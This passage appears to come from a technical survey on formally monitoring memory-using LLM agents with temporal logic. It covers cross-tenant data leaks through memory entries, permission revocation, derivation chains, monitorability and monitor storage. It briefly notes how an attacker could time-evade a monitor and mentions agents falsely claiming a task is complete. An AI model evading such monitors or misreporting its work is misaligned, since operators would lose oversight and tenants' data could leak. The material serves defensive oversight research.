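If the policy forbids every cross-tenant read, V1 is enough without the memory clause. V2 and V3 each add a further condition to V1 with AND, so they can match only where V1 matches. Under a total ban, every V1 match is a violation, so the further condition can only remove correct alarms, as it does in the third case above. V1 also contains no temporal operator, so a monitor can evaluate it from the current event alone, and restarting the monitor with each session doesn't affect the result.

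The memory clause would still help with diagnosis, because the answer to V2 includes an entry and the session that wrote it, though an operator could get the same information by searching the log after an alarm from V1.

The history starts to matter when the policy permits some cross-tenant reads, such as reads by the outside accountant, who may see both tenants' records. The operator may want to allow reads that the accountant asks for and flag reads that an old note prompted. The current event is the same in both cases. V3 could distinguish them if "influenced" were accurate. V2, however, would flag every such read in a session that had retrieved any old note.

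History also matters when a memory entry has lost its owner, as B's summary has in the last row of the table. Suppose the harness logs an event start(s, t) when it opens session s for tenant t. A formula can then look back for whose records the writing session had read:

```
V4:  retrieve(s, m) AND (ONCE start(s, t))
     AND (ONCE (write(q, m) AND (ONCE read(q, v, r, u))))
     AND NOT t = u
```

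V4 matches when a session for A retrieves an entry from a session that had previously read B's record. It flags too much, because the entry may contain nothing from that record. V4 needs the history only because the store doesn't keep each entry's owner. If it did, the retrieve event could include the owner along with the acting tenant, and the simple comparison in V1 would work for entries too.

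### Permissions, revocation and time limits

A policy that permits some reads has to specify when a permission is valid. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, give an MFOTL formula for the requirement that a user's consent must come before any use of their data. It applies ONCE to the consent event, and its variables tie each consent to one user, application and purpose. But ONCE never forgets, so a user who has consented can never take it back. SINCE can express withdrawal. Let permit(t, u) record that owner u allows tenant t to read its records, and revoke(t, u) that u has ended this. A permission is then in force if nobody has revoked it since it was given, and a limit of 24 hours goes on the operator:

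```
V5:  read(s, t, r, u) AND NOT t = u
     AND NOT ((NOT revoke(t, u)) SINCE[0, 24h] permit(t, u))
```

Suppose B gives A permission on Monday at 09:00, revokes it at 15:00 and renews it on Tuesday at 09:00. The three ways of writing the permission then treat A's reads as follows:

| Time of read | ONCE | SINCE | SINCE[0, 24h] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 12:00 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Monday 18:00 | Allowed | Violation | Violation |
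| Tuesday 12:00 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Wednesday 12:00 | Allowed | Allowed | Violation |

SINCE requires "no revocation" only after the time point of the permission. If a permission and its revocation are logged in the same database, and so share a time point, the permission still holds. An author who wants the revocation to take precedence must write "permit(t, u) AND NOT revoke(t, u)" on the right of SINCE.

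Some permissions should cover a single read. Burattin and colleagues list a pattern called alternate precedence, in which every B must have its own earlier A. For the agent, the permission clause inside V5's outer NOT becomes "PREVIOUS ((NOT EXISTS s, r. read(s, t, r, u)) SINCE permit(t, u))". The read must then follow a permission that no other read has used.

*Consent verification monitoring* (2022) distinguishes non-retroactive withdrawal of consent, which stops new collection but leaves earlier data available, from retroactive withdrawal, which covers the earlier data too. Revocation under V5 is non-retroactive. After B revokes A's permission, the agent may not open B's records for A, but it can still retrieve a summary that it wrote the day before. Adding V5's permission clause, including its NOT, to V4 makes withdrawal retroactive. V4 then matches whenever a session for A retrieves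 an entry that may contain B's data while no permission is in force.

A 24-hour limit is safe on a permission but risky on the memory clause, because an attacker could evade V2 by waiting more than a day. Suppose session 2 of the example wrote m2 on Wednesday at 09:00, and session 3 retrieved it on Thursday at 10:00. With ONCE[0, 24h] in front of the write event, V2 would no longer match. Nested limits add up because each interval counts back from the time point at which its own subformula is evaluated. A 24-hour limit on the retrieval and another on the write therefore reach back up to 48 hours together.

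A set of reasonable rules can still have an unintended gap. In *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2022) study a health-data rule that nobody may access an out-of-date value. SINCE expresses this as the condition that no different value has arrived since the system stored the one being accessed. A similar formula could forbid an agent to act on an outdated memory entry. They checked whether three requirements for a data centre, each with a time limit in hours, guaranteed the rule. Their tool found a trace that met all three requirements but broke the rule, because the centre could collect the same item again with a new value. A fourth requirement, against collecting an item twice, closed the gap. The check needs no log, so an author can run it before the system exists.

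### Chains of derived entries

V2 finds m2 but not m1, the note that started the trouble. Adding the event derive(n, m) to the memory clause takes it one step further back:

```
ONCE (retrieve(s, n) AND (ONCE derive(n, m)) AND (ONCE write(q, m)) AND NOT q = s)
```

This finds m1 and session 1. It handles exactly one derivation, and each further link needs another variable and another derive event. An author can join the versions for one to ten links with OR, but an agent that rewrites its summary every night will exceed ten links on the eleventh night. Limiting the size of the memory store does not limit the length of the chain, because the agent may delete each old summary after replacing it.

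The formula needs the transitive closure of "derive", the relation that connects an entry to everything it descends from through any number of steps. Zingg, Krstić and colleagues, in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, add a construct for this to VeriMon, an MFOTL monitor whose correctness they have proved with the proof assistant Isabelle. The construct, LetPast, defines a new table that may refer to its own earlier contents. One of their examples follows chains of computer processes that start other processes, and the same pattern works for memory entries:

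```
V6:  LETPAST from(n, o) :=
         derive(n, o)
         OR (PREVIOUS from(n, o))
         OR (EXISTS k. (derive(n, k) AND (PREVIOUS from(k, o))))
     IN  read(s, t, r, u) AND NOT t = u
         AND (ONCE (retrieve(s, n) AND from(n, o)))
         AND (ONCE write(q, o)) AND NOT q = s
```

An entry n descends from o if the agent has just derived n from o, if n already descended from o at the previous time point, or if the agent has just derived n from some k that already descended from o. In the example, the table gains the row (m2, m1) at step 4 and keeps it. At step 6, V6 matches with o = m1 and q = 1, which takes the operator back to session 1. If the agent later derives m3 from m2, the table gains (m3, m2) and (m3, m1), and the formula stays the same however long the chain becomes.

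LetPast allows the new table to refer to itself only at strictly earlier time points, so PREVIOUS appears before both recursive uses of "from". This restriction guarantees that the definition has exactly one solution, even if it contains negation, and lets the monitor fill the table one time point at a time. Zingg and colleagues show that, even with this restriction, a formula with LetPast can simulate any Turing machine, one step per time point. A monitor can always compute the answer for the current time point, but no general procedure can decide whether such a formula will ever match.

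V6 depends on the order of the log. If derive(m3, m2) reaches the monitor before derive(m2, m1), the row (m3, m1) never appears. Zingg and colleagues give a longer definition that accepts links in any order, but like V6 it assumes a single event at each time point. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting all the facts that one tool call creates into one time point, because spreading them out distorts time limits in monitors that advance the clock with every event. Following this advice can break the single-event assumption. If one call turns m1 into m2 and m2 into m3, both links arrive together and V6 cannot join them. The harness would have to log such derivations at separate time points with the same timestamp, or record the combined link itself. It should also give each version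 of an edited entry a new identifier, since otherwise the new text inherits the old text's ancestors.

DejaVu also supports recursion. In *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification*, Havelund and Peled show that first-order LTL cannot express some properties, and they add recursive rules to express them.

### Is recursion really necessary?

Plain first-order logic cannot define transitive closure. *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023) states this established theorem for databases: no first-order query returns the transitive closure of an arbitrary relation. A first-order formula of fixed size can examine only limited neighbourhoods of a network, so it cannot tell one very long ring of links from two separate long rings, even though every element leads to every other only in the single ring.

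MFOTL also has time, so the theorem does not carry over automatically. Zingg and colleagues only "conjecture" that MFOTL cannot express transitive closure.

Kekatos and colleagues consider an agent that handles casualty records stored across a network of computers. One rule forbids a record from being on any computer that has a path of open channels to an unauthorised computer. They state that no single MFOTL formula correctly detects violations of this rule in networks of every size, but give only a sketch of the proof. The rule requires reachability, which first-order logic cannot define for networks of unlimited size. MFOTL's temporal operators do not remove this limit, because they range over time points and do not add a transitive closure of the links present at a single time point.

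The proposition has limits that matter for memory. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a formula can list all the possible paths when the network has a known maximum size, and they make no claim about logics with recursion. Their argument concerns links that are all present at the same time point, whereas an agent's derivations are spread over the trace, where ONCE and SINCE might conceivably follow them in order.

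A reduction to an older theorem suggests that no MFOTL formula can express descent through any number of steps. By that theorem, no first-order formula can decide whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, even if it can refer to the order of the sequence. Suppose an agent keeps a left note and a right note and rewrites both every night. On a night marked 0, it derives each new note from the old one on the same side, and on a night marked 1, from the old one on the opposite side. The latest left note then descends from the first left note exactly when the number of 1s is even. Each note is identified by its night and side, so any MFOTL formula about these notes translates into a first-order formula about the sequence of nights. An MFOTL formula for descent would therefore decide evenness, which the theorem rules out. This argument is only an outline, but it covers derivations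 that arrive one at a time and in order.

An operator who wants to use a monitor without recursion can have the harness trace each entry's ancestors instead. Whenever the harness stores a derived entry, it copies the full list of ancestors and logs each one as a separate fact, ancestor(n, o). Plain MFOTL can then look up m1 in a single step, but the monitor depends on the harness to compute the chain correctly.

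## Which properties can be decided from a finite trace?

A finite trace can prove a violation of a safety property but not of a liveness property, and some rules combine both kinds. A rule's wording usually shows whether a monitor could ever detect a violation, and small changes in wording often change whether it could.

### Good prefixes, bad prefixes and three verdicts

The theory treats the full behaviour of a system as an infinite trace, because nobody knows in advance which event will be the last. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that monitoring should keep this view, because the system continues after the observation ends. A finite trace u is a bad prefix if every infinite continuation of u breaks the rule, and a good prefix if every infinite continuation keeps it.

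Three-valued LTL, or LTL₃, turns these definitions into verdicts:

```
verdict(u, φ) =  true    if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
                 false   if every infinite continuation of u violates φ
                 ?       otherwise
```

The verdicts "true" and "false" are final, because if a longer trace begins with u, every continuation of it is also a continuation of u. For the rule that V2 never matches, the verdict on the three-session example is "?" through step 5 and "false" from step 6 on.

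A simpler monitor could check at each event whether the trace would satisfy the rule if it ended there, but later events could change the result. For the rule "the agent eventually deletes entry m1", it would report "false" until the deletion and "true" afterwards, so an operator could not act on "false". LTL₃ instead gives "?" until the deletion.

Just as every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, every trace that satisfies a co-safety property has a good prefix. The rule about deleting m1 is a co-safety property. A property is co-safety exactly when its negation is a safety property. For most safety properties the only possible verdicts are "false" and "?", so the verdict on V2 is still "?" after two years of logs without a violation.

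### Monitorability

Some rules are worth monitoring even though they are neither safety nor co-safety properties. In 2006, Pnueli and Zaks proposed a broader test, which a property passes for a finite trace u if some finite continuation turns u into a good or bad prefix. A property is usually called monitorable if it passes for every finite trace u. This means that after any finite trace, some further events would settle the verdict, though those events may never occur.

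*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that every safety property is monitorable.

- If every continuation of u keeps the rule, then u is already a good prefix.
- If some infinite continuation breaks the rule, the resulting infinite trace has a bad prefix, because the rule is a safety property. If that bad prefix is longer than u, it is a finite continuation of u that settles the verdict. If not, u already contains it, so u is bad too.

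The proof for co-safety is the same with "good" and "bad" swapped. Aceto and colleagues assume a finite set of possible events and leave infinite sets to future work, but this argument doesn't depend on that assumption. It therefore also applies to rules about unlimited numbers of sessions and memory entries.

"The agent reviews its memory store infinitely often" is not monitorable. After any finite trace, the agent can still satisfy the rule by reviewing the store at every later event, or violate it by never reviewing the store again. So no finite trace is good or bad, and a monitor can never reach a verdict. A finite trace that no finite continuation can make good or bad is called an "ugly prefix", and every finite trace is ugly for this rule.

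Joining finitely many monitorable rules with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another monitorable rule, but Amjad and colleagues show that joining infinitely many may not. For example, "at least n reviews" is monitorable for every number n, because the nth review settles it. Joining these rules for all n with "and" requires infinitely many reviews, which no finite trace can confirm or rule out.

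### Classifying cross-session rules

The next table applies these definitions to rules about an agent with memory.

| Rule | Bad prefixes? | Good prefixes? | Class | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 never matches | Yes | No | Safety | Yes |
| The agent eventually deletes m1 | No | Yes | Co-safety | Yes |
| The agent never reads B's records, and eventually deletes m1 | Yes | No | Neither | Yes |
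| The agent eventually honours every deletion request | No | No | Neither | No |
| The agent honours every deletion request within 30 days | Yes | No | Safety | Yes |
| Each session deletes its temporary notes before it ends | Yes | No | Safety | Yes |
| The agent reviews its memory store infinitely often | No | No | Neither | No |

V2 refers only to the current event and earlier ones, so "V2 never matches" has the form "always P" and is therefore a safety property by Roşu's theorem. The same is true of the rules based on V1, V4, V5 and V6. It is also true of the rule based on V3, as long as the "influenced" table already has the relevant row when the read occurs.

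The third rule in the table is monitorable because a read of B's records at any time would settle the verdict. But if the agent never reads those records and never deletes m1, it breaks the rule without triggering an alarm. Either verdict, "true" or "false", counts toward monitorability, whereas the operator of a security monitor mainly needs to hear about violations. Aceto and colleagues prove that a monitor can detect every violation of a property, without false alarms, exactly when the property is a safety property. For a rule about tenants' data, knowing that it is a safety property is therefore more useful than knowing that it is monitorable.

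The rule that the agent must eventually honour every deletion request is a liveness property, so it has no bad prefix. It has no good prefix either, because after any finite trace someone could make a new request that the agent never honours. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) uses a rule of the same form, that a system eventually answers each request, as a standard example of a property that no monitor can decide.

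### Deadlines and the ends of sessions

A deadline of 30 days turns the deletion rule into a safety property. Let ask(m) record a request to delete entry m, and delete(m) the deletion itself. The violation formula is:

```
V7:  (NOT delete(m)) SINCE[>30d] ask(m)
```

V7 matches if someone asked more than 30 days ago for m to be deleted and the agent has not deleted it since. If the request arrives at 09:00 on 1 March, the deadline is 09:00 on 31 March. The first event after that completes a bad prefix unless the agent has deleted m by then.

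The monitor evaluates V7 only when an event arrives, so it can miss a late deletion entirely. Suppose the system is idle from 30 March to 5 April, and the first event on 5 April is the late deletion. V7 does not match before the deletion, because there is no event at which to evaluate it, and it does not match at the deletion, because "NOT delete(m)" is then false. If the harness also logs a clock event every hour, the monitor will detect a missed deadline within about an hour. A deadline can also count events, like the rule in *SoK* that a drift alarm must fire within k steps. That version needs no clock, but it suits legal deadlines badly, because a busy agent might complete k steps in a minute.

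The end of a session can also serve as a deadline for the rule about temporary notes. If the harness logs an event end(s) when session s finishes, the rule is definitely violated if s still has undeleted notes at that event. More generally, Aceto and colleagues observe that every property is monitorable if all traces are finite and the monitor can detect where they end. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a warning system for LLM agents, uses rules written in a version of LTL for finite traces. One rule is that the agent must not claim to have completed a task before verifying the result.

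A memory store has no event comparable to the end of a session. Its operator may eventually shut it down, but until then nothing in the log marks an event as the last. A monitor can therefore decide the requirement "The agent eventually deletes the note" within a session but not across sessions, unless the requirement includes a time limit. Even within a session, the harness must log the end reliably. A session that crashes without an end event never breaks the rule about temporary notes, even if it leaves some behind.

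Knowledge of the system can also make a rule decidable. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) point out in *Towards Partial Monitoring* that assumptions about how the system behaves can make a property monitorable or unmonitorable. Suppose the harness processes deletion requests in a nightly job and never retries a failed deletion. A request still open after the job will then stay open forever, so a monitor can report a violation of "the agent eventually honours every deletion request" the next morning. This assumption is reasonable because it concerns ordinary code in the harness. A similar assumption about the LLM's behaviour would be much harder to justify.

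### Rival definitions of monitorability

Researchers disagree on what "monitorable" means. Aceto and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in the guarantees researchers expect from a monitor. The table below lists some of these guarantees from strictest to loosest. A rule that meets one guarantee also meets all those below it.

| Guarantee | Example of a rule that meets it |
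|---|---|
| Every trace eventually gets a final verdict | The first event in the trace is the start of a session |
| Every violation eventually gets the verdict "false" | V2 never matches |
| After any finite trace, a final verdict is still possible | The agent never reads B's records, and eventually deletes m1 |
| At least one finite trace gets a final verdict | An administrator approves sharing before the first cross-tenant read, or the agent reviews its memory store infinitely often |
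| The monitor never gives a wrong verdict | The agent reviews its memory store infinitely often |

The rule about sharing is monitorable under only one of the two common readings of Pnueli and Zaks's definition. If the approval comes first, the agent has kept the rule and the verdict is "true". If a cross-tenant read comes first, the outcome depends on whether the agent reviews the store infinitely often, so no verdict is possible. The rule is therefore not monitorable under the usual reading, which requires that every finite trace can still lead to a verdict. It is monitorable under the looser reading, known as weak monitorability, which requires only one trace that leads to a verdict. Aceto and colleagues think that Pnueli and Zaks probably intended the looser reading, since they called a property non-monitorable only if no trace could lead to a verdict.

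Weakly monitorable rules do not combine safely, which is a good argument for the stricter reading. Consider the rules "the first session is for tenant A, or the agent reviews its store infinitely often" and "the first session is not for tenant A, or the agent reviews its store infinitely often". Each is weakly monitorable because the first session can satisfy it. Together they require infinitely many reviews, which no monitor can check. Amjad and colleagues use a pair of formulas like this to show that "and" does not preserve weak monitorability. An operator who adds rules one at a time could therefore end up with a set that cannot be monitored.

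*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) describes the looser reading as aimed at properties that fail the stricter tests but are still useful to monitor. Pnueli and Zaks's original question, which concerns one particular trace, also makes sense for a store that is already two years old. The operator needs to know only whether a verdict is still possible after the store's actual history, not whether one would be possible after every conceivable history.

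For a propositional LTL formula, a program can test monitorability by building the monitor as a finite-state machine and checking that every state marked "?" can still reach "true" or "false". *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) gives an upper limit on the machine's size that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although the handwritten safety rules in *PrefixGuard* needed only two to four states each. The exact difficulty of the test seems to be unsettled. Bauer argued that it is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Bollig's 2026 lecture notes list PSPACE only as a lower bound for LTL formulas and exponential space as the upper bound. Rules of the form "always P", where P concerns only the past, don't need the test because they are all safety properties.

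### Monitoring part of a property

Some non-monitorable rules can still produce verdicts, so Ferrando and Cardoso argue against discarding them. They add a fourth verdict, "give up", for ugly prefixes, after which no final verdict is reachable. Their program takes an ordinary monitor and relabels every such "?" state as "give up". For the sharing rule, the new monitor would initially output "?", then change to "true" if the approval comes before the cross-tenant read, or to "give up" if the read comes first. After a "give up" verdict, the operator knows that the rule is no longer being checked and can free the monitor's memory.

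One test of partial monitoring used rules for a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear plant. One rule required different actions at different radiation levels. After a high reading, the rover eventually had to move to decontamination, and the monitor could still confirm that it did. After a medium reading, the rover had to keep inspecting tanks forever, so the monitor stopped without a verdict. For a rule that said only "always eventually inspect tank 1", the monitor stopped before the first event. Partial monitoring therefore helps only when part of a rule is decidable.

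*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) shows how to find the part of a property whose violations a monitor can detect from a finite trace. Every property P has a best safety approximation, the strictest safety property that P implies. The two have the same bad prefixes, so a monitor for the approximation reports every violation of P that any monitor could report. For example, the rule "the agent eventually honours every deletion request and never retrieves an entry after deleting it" has the safety approximation "the agent never retrieves an entry after deleting it". The approximation of the first half alone allows every trace, so its monitor would never raise an alarm.

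A monitor can also give provisional answers. RV-LTL, a variant that Amjad and colleagues discuss, replaces "?" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on whether the trace would satisfy the rule if it ended now. For the deletion rule without a deadline, the answer is "presumably false" whenever a request is open. This reminds the operator of unfinished work but cannot prove that the agent has broken the rule, because the next event may reverse the answer.

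### Checking the past is easier than predicting the future

Even when a bad prefix exists, a program may be unable to recognise it. In *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, Bauer, Küster and Vegliach compare two problems. The word problem is to decide whether a finite trace, treated as complete, satisfies a formula. The prefix problem is to decide whether the trace is a good (or bad) prefix, which requires reasoning about every possible continuation. They study both problems for LTL and for LTL^FO, a first-order version whose variables range over the data in the current event.

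| Logic | Word problem | Prefix problem |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | At most proportional to formula length times trace length | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL^FO | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |

The prefix problem is harder even without variables. A finite trace u is bad for φ exactly when no infinite trace both begins with u and satisfies φ, so the monitor has to solve a satisfiability problem and cannot simply combine the verdicts on the parts of a formula. For example, every infinite trace satisfies "the agent reviews its store infinitely often, or at some point it stops reviewing for good", although no finite trace decides either half. A monitor that recognises every good prefix must therefore answer "true" before the first event.

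When formulas have variables, the word problem becomes PSPACE-complete because a formula can nest many quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). The hardness proof uses a trace with a single event, so all the difficulty comes from the formula, and we can infer little from it about how hard it is to check a long log against a short policy. The upper bound assumes that the functions and checks in the formula don't themselves take too much computation.

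The prefix problem for LTL^FO is undecidable, so no program can solve it for every formula and trace. The proof uses Post's Correspondence Problem. An instance is a list of pairs of strings, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ). The question is whether some sequence of the pairs, with repetition allowed, gives the same string when we join up the x's as when we join up the y's. No algorithm can answer this for every list, but a program can easily check whether a particular string w is a solution. Let solves(w) be that check, and consider this rule:

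```
NEXT (EXISTS w. store(w) AND solves(w))
```

The rule requires the second event to store a solution to the list in the first event. After the first event, the trace is a bad prefix exactly when the list has no solution. No monitor can recognise every bad prefix, because it would then decide Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable.

This rule is unrealistic for an agent, but the same obstacle arises in more ordinary logics. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach cite a result by Jan Chomicki for a temporal logic much like MFOTL, with finite tables and no function symbols. Chomicki showed that, for some formulas, no program can even list all the finite traces that can still be extended to satisfy the formula.

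Therefore, no monitor for LTL^FO can recognise every good and bad prefix. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach built one that is sound but incomplete. Its "true" and "false" verdicts are always correct, but it may return "?" on a trace that is already good or bad.

### Why rules about the past work in practice

A monitor can check a rule of the form "always P" without considering how the trace might continue, provided P refers only to the present and the past. At each event, the monitor checks whether P holds, which is a word problem and therefore decidable. If P fails, no later event can change that, so the trace is a bad prefix and the monitor is correct to raise an alarm. Every trace that breaks the rule has an event where P fails, so the monitor catches every violation.

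In past form, the rule based on Post's problem becomes "always, if this is the second event, it stores a solution". The prefix problem is as hard as before, and it may be impossible to tell after the first event whether a violation is inevitable. But the monitor now waits for the second event and checks whether it stores a solution.

Many rules for agents already have this form. In a typical example from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an irreversible action on an object requires earlier approval for that object. First-order monitors such as MonPoly and DejaVu can decide rules like this directly.

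The drawback is that an alarm can come later than the first bad prefix. Most of the formulas discussed so far have no such delay. V1, V2, V4, V5 and V6 can match only when the agent reads a record or retrieves an entry. An agent that has not yet broken one of these rules could avoid breaking it by doing neither from then on, so the trace so far cannot be a bad prefix. Step 6 is therefore the earliest that a sound monitor could report the violation in the three-session example.

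A past-only monitor can report a violation late when two rules conflict. Suppose the agent must keep every entry for at least 90 days and must honour every deletion request within 30 days. The agent writes an entry on day 1, and on day 10 a user asks the agent to delete it. The agent must now delete the entry by day 40 but keep it until day 91, so a violation is certain on day 10. A monitor that recognised every bad prefix would report it that day. A past-only monitor reports nothing until the agent deletes the entry too early or misses the deadline on day 40. Whoever wrote the rules could have found this conflict before deployment with the kind of satisfiability check that Feng and colleagues ran on their data-centre requirements.

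An operator may also want a warning when a violation is likely but not yet certain, such as when session 3 retrieves m2 at step 5. LTL₃ cannot provide this warning because its verdict is "?" whether the risk is 1% or 99%. *PrefixGuard* estimates the probability of a violation by combining the monitor for a rule with a statistical model of the agent's runs. These estimates depend on how well the model predicts future runs, so a warning can be wrong even when the log is complete and the rule is exact.

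## How much must the monitor remember?

A monitor can decide a rule about the past at every event only if it has kept the right facts from earlier events. How much it must keep depends mainly on whether the rule has variables. A fixed amount of storage is enough for a rule without variables, however long the trace becomes, but a rule with variables may require more storage every day the agent runs.

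### Bits, automata and tables

Havelund and Roşu's method keeps one yes-or-no value for each ONCE or SINCE, so a formula with ten such operators and no variables needs about ten bits. Operators with time limits need more memory. To check whether p held exactly 100 steps ago, a monitor must track which of the last 100 steps p held at. Demir and Ulus (2026), in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, store these steps as intervals, merging neighbouring steps into one. The worst case is a p that alternates between true and false, where an operator that looks back b steps needs at most about b/2 intervals. For N subformulas with limits of up to B steps, the total is of order N × B. Their program reserves this memory once, before the trace begins.

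A monitor for three-valued LTL can require far more computation and memory, because it also has to determine which futures could still satisfy the rule. The usual construction starts with an automaton whose states are sets of subformulas that might hold, so n subformulas give up to 2^n states. Several of these states may be possible at once, so the monitor tracks sets of states, of which there can be 2^(2^n). That is 65,536 for n = 4 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Handwritten rules usually stay far below this doubly exponential limit. Almost all of the computation and memory also goes into building the automaton. During the run, the monitor updates only a record of its current state, and that record does not grow with the trace.

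A first-order monitor keeps tables of data, such as which session wrote which entry. Their size depends on what the agent does.

### How MonPoly updates its tables

MonPoly treats a formula as a tree of database operations, as Basin, Krstić and colleagues explain in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*. At each time point, MonPoly fills the tables at the leaves with the new events and works upwards. AND becomes a join, which combines rows that agree on their shared variables. A condition such as "NOT q = s" becomes a filter on the joined rows. Most of the tables are temporary, and only the temporal operators keep tables between time points.

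V2 has two temporal operators:

```
V2:  read(s, t, r, u) AND NOT t = u
     AND (ONCE (retrieve(s, m) AND (ONCE write(q, m)) AND NOT q = s))
```

The inner ONCE keeps a table of rows (q, m), meaning that session q has written entry m. The outer ONCE keeps a table of rows (s, m, q), meaning that session s has retrieved entry m, which a different session q had written. The names "Written" and "Loaded" will do for these tables. On the three-session example, they change as follows:

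| Step | Event | Written | Loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write(1, m1) | (1, m1) | Empty |
| 2 | retrieve(2, m1) | (1, m1) | (2, m1, 1) |
| 3 | write(2, m2) | (1, m1), (2, m2) | (2, m1, 1) |
| 4 | derive(m2, m1) | No change | No change |
| 5 | retrieve(3, m2) | No change | (2, m1, 1), (3, m2, 2) |
| 6 | read(3, A, r9, B) | No change | No change |

At step 2, MonPoly joins the new row (2, m1) with Written and gets (2, m1, 1). Sessions 1 and 2 differ, so this row passes the filter and goes into Loaded. Step 5 works the same way. At step 6, the read passes the test that A and B differ, and MonPoly joins it with the rows of Loaded for session 3. It finds (3, m2, 2) and reports a violation with m = m2 and q = 2. MonPoly doesn't need to reread the log, because the two tables hold everything that V2 needs from the first five events.

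If an operator has a time limit, the monitor also stores a timestamp with each row. At each time point, MonPoly updates ONCE[0, 30d] by removing rows more than 30 days old, then adding the new ones. If a row occurs again, the new timestamp replaces the old one. The latest timestamp is enough because the window extends to the present. For a window such as "between 10 and 20 days ago", the monitor needs earlier timestamps too, since the latest occurrence may be too recent while an older one qualifies. In a benchmark that *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) describes as pathological, MonPoly stored every occurrence inside the window of a SINCE and did not scale.

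SINCE can also shrink a table. For the permission clause of V5, "(NOT revoke(t, u)) SINCE permit(t, u)", MonPoly adds the row (t, u) when a permission arrives and deletes it when a revocation arrives. With 1,000 tenants, the table can never have more than 999,000 rows, one for each ordered pair of different tenants.

The same operator can trim V2. Once a session has ended it will make no more reads, so its rows in Loaded are useless, but V2 does not mention the end of a session and MonPoly therefore keeps them. An author can replace the outer ONCE:

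```
(NOT end(s)) SINCE (retrieve(s, m) AND (ONCE write(q, m)) AND NOT q = s)
```

MonPoly now drops a session's rows when the session ends, and the results stay the same as long as no session reads anything after its end event. The Written relation is harder to trim because it gains a row for every entry that any session writes, and a session next year might retrieve any of those entries.

### Trace-length dependence

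A monitor is trace-length dependent if its stored state has to grow as the trace grows. The cause can be either the algorithm or the rule, and an experiment in *From propositional to first-order monitoring* shows both cases. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach compared their automata-based monitor with one that rewrites the formula after each event to state what must still hold. They ran both monitors on five random traces of 100 events for each formula. On one formula, the rewriting monitor grew because it kept adding copies of a requirement it already had, even though the copies could not affect the verdict. The automata-based monitor stayed roughly the same size.

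On another formula, both monitors used more and more memory because they had to keep every value that had appeared in a certain kind of event until a condition held for that value. If the condition never holds for a value, no algorithm can safely discard it.

For formulas that do not force such growth, the 2013 paper gives a bound on the size of its monitor:

```
O( |σ|^depth(φ) × 2^|cl(φ)| )
```

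|σ| is the number of facts in the current event, and depth(φ) is how deeply the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" are nested. The set cl(φ) contains the subformulas of φ and their negations, with each quantified subformula counted as one unit. The first factor arises because each quantifier starts a submonitor for every matching fact in the event, and nesting multiplies their number. The second factor is the size of one submonitor's automaton. With 10 facts, two nested quantifiers and 12 formulas in cl(φ), the expression gives 100 × 4,096 = 409,600. If the harness logs one fact per event, the first factor is 1.

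The bound does not depend on the length of the trace. However, it covers only formulas already known to be trace-length independent, and Bauer, Küster and Vegliach left open whether a program can recognise such formulas. This problem does not arise in LTL, which has no variables, because every LTL formula has a monitor of fixed size.

V2 does force the monitor's memory to grow, at least if the monitor receives only the events. Basin and colleagues state that no algorithm can keep storage independent of trace length for every first-order rule, and that in the worst case a monitor needs memory proportional to the whole trace so far. MonPoly can need even more, because a join may produce several rows from one event. In their 2017 description of the tool, Basin and colleagues say only that its worst-case space is polynomial in the size of the trace read so far.

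*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) considers an even simpler rule, that every value in a certain kind of event must be new. No fixed amount of space is enough to check this rule either, even if every message arrives in order. An operator might well want it for an agent's memory, since V6 gives wrong ancestors if two versions of an entry share an identifier.

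### The minimum for exact recall

A counting argument shows that no encoding can avoid this memory requirement. Suppose there are N possible identifiers, n different ones have appeared so far, and any identifier may come next. If two histories contain different sets of n identifiers, some identifier x appears in the first history but not in the second. If x comes next, it breaks the rule after the first history but not after the second. A monitor that stored the same state after both histories would give the same verdict on x, and would be wrong in one of the two cases. The monitor therefore needs a different state for each possible set of n identifiers.

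The monitor therefore needs a different state for each possible set, and there are (N choose n) of them. Since b bits can represent only 2^b states:

```
b  ≥  log2 (N choose n)
   ≈  n × (log2(N/n) + 1.44)     when n is much smaller than N
```

For example, there are 28 ways to choose 2 identifiers from 8, so the monitor needs at least 5 bits.

The argument assumes that every answer must be exact and that any identifier may come next. Relaxing either assumption can save space. A Bloom filter does so by giving up exact answers. The second assumption would be too pessimistic for V2 if the harness logs every write, gives each version of an entry a new identifier and retrieves only what is in the store. Every retrieved entry would then have a logged write, so the monitor could decide whether V2 matches by checking only whether the current session wrote the entry. It would need the rest of Written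 only to name which other session wrote it.

### What a year of entries would take

Suppose that 1,000 tenants each write 200 entries a day, for a total of 73 million a year, and that each identifier takes 32 bytes.

| What the monitor keeps | Storage after a year |
|---|---|
| Every identifier | 2.3 GB |
| An 8-byte hash of every identifier | 584 MB |
| The identifiers from the last 30 days | 192 MB |
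| A Bloom filter with 1% error | About 88 MB |
| One bit per entry, if the harness numbers entries 1, 2, 3 and so on | 9 MB |

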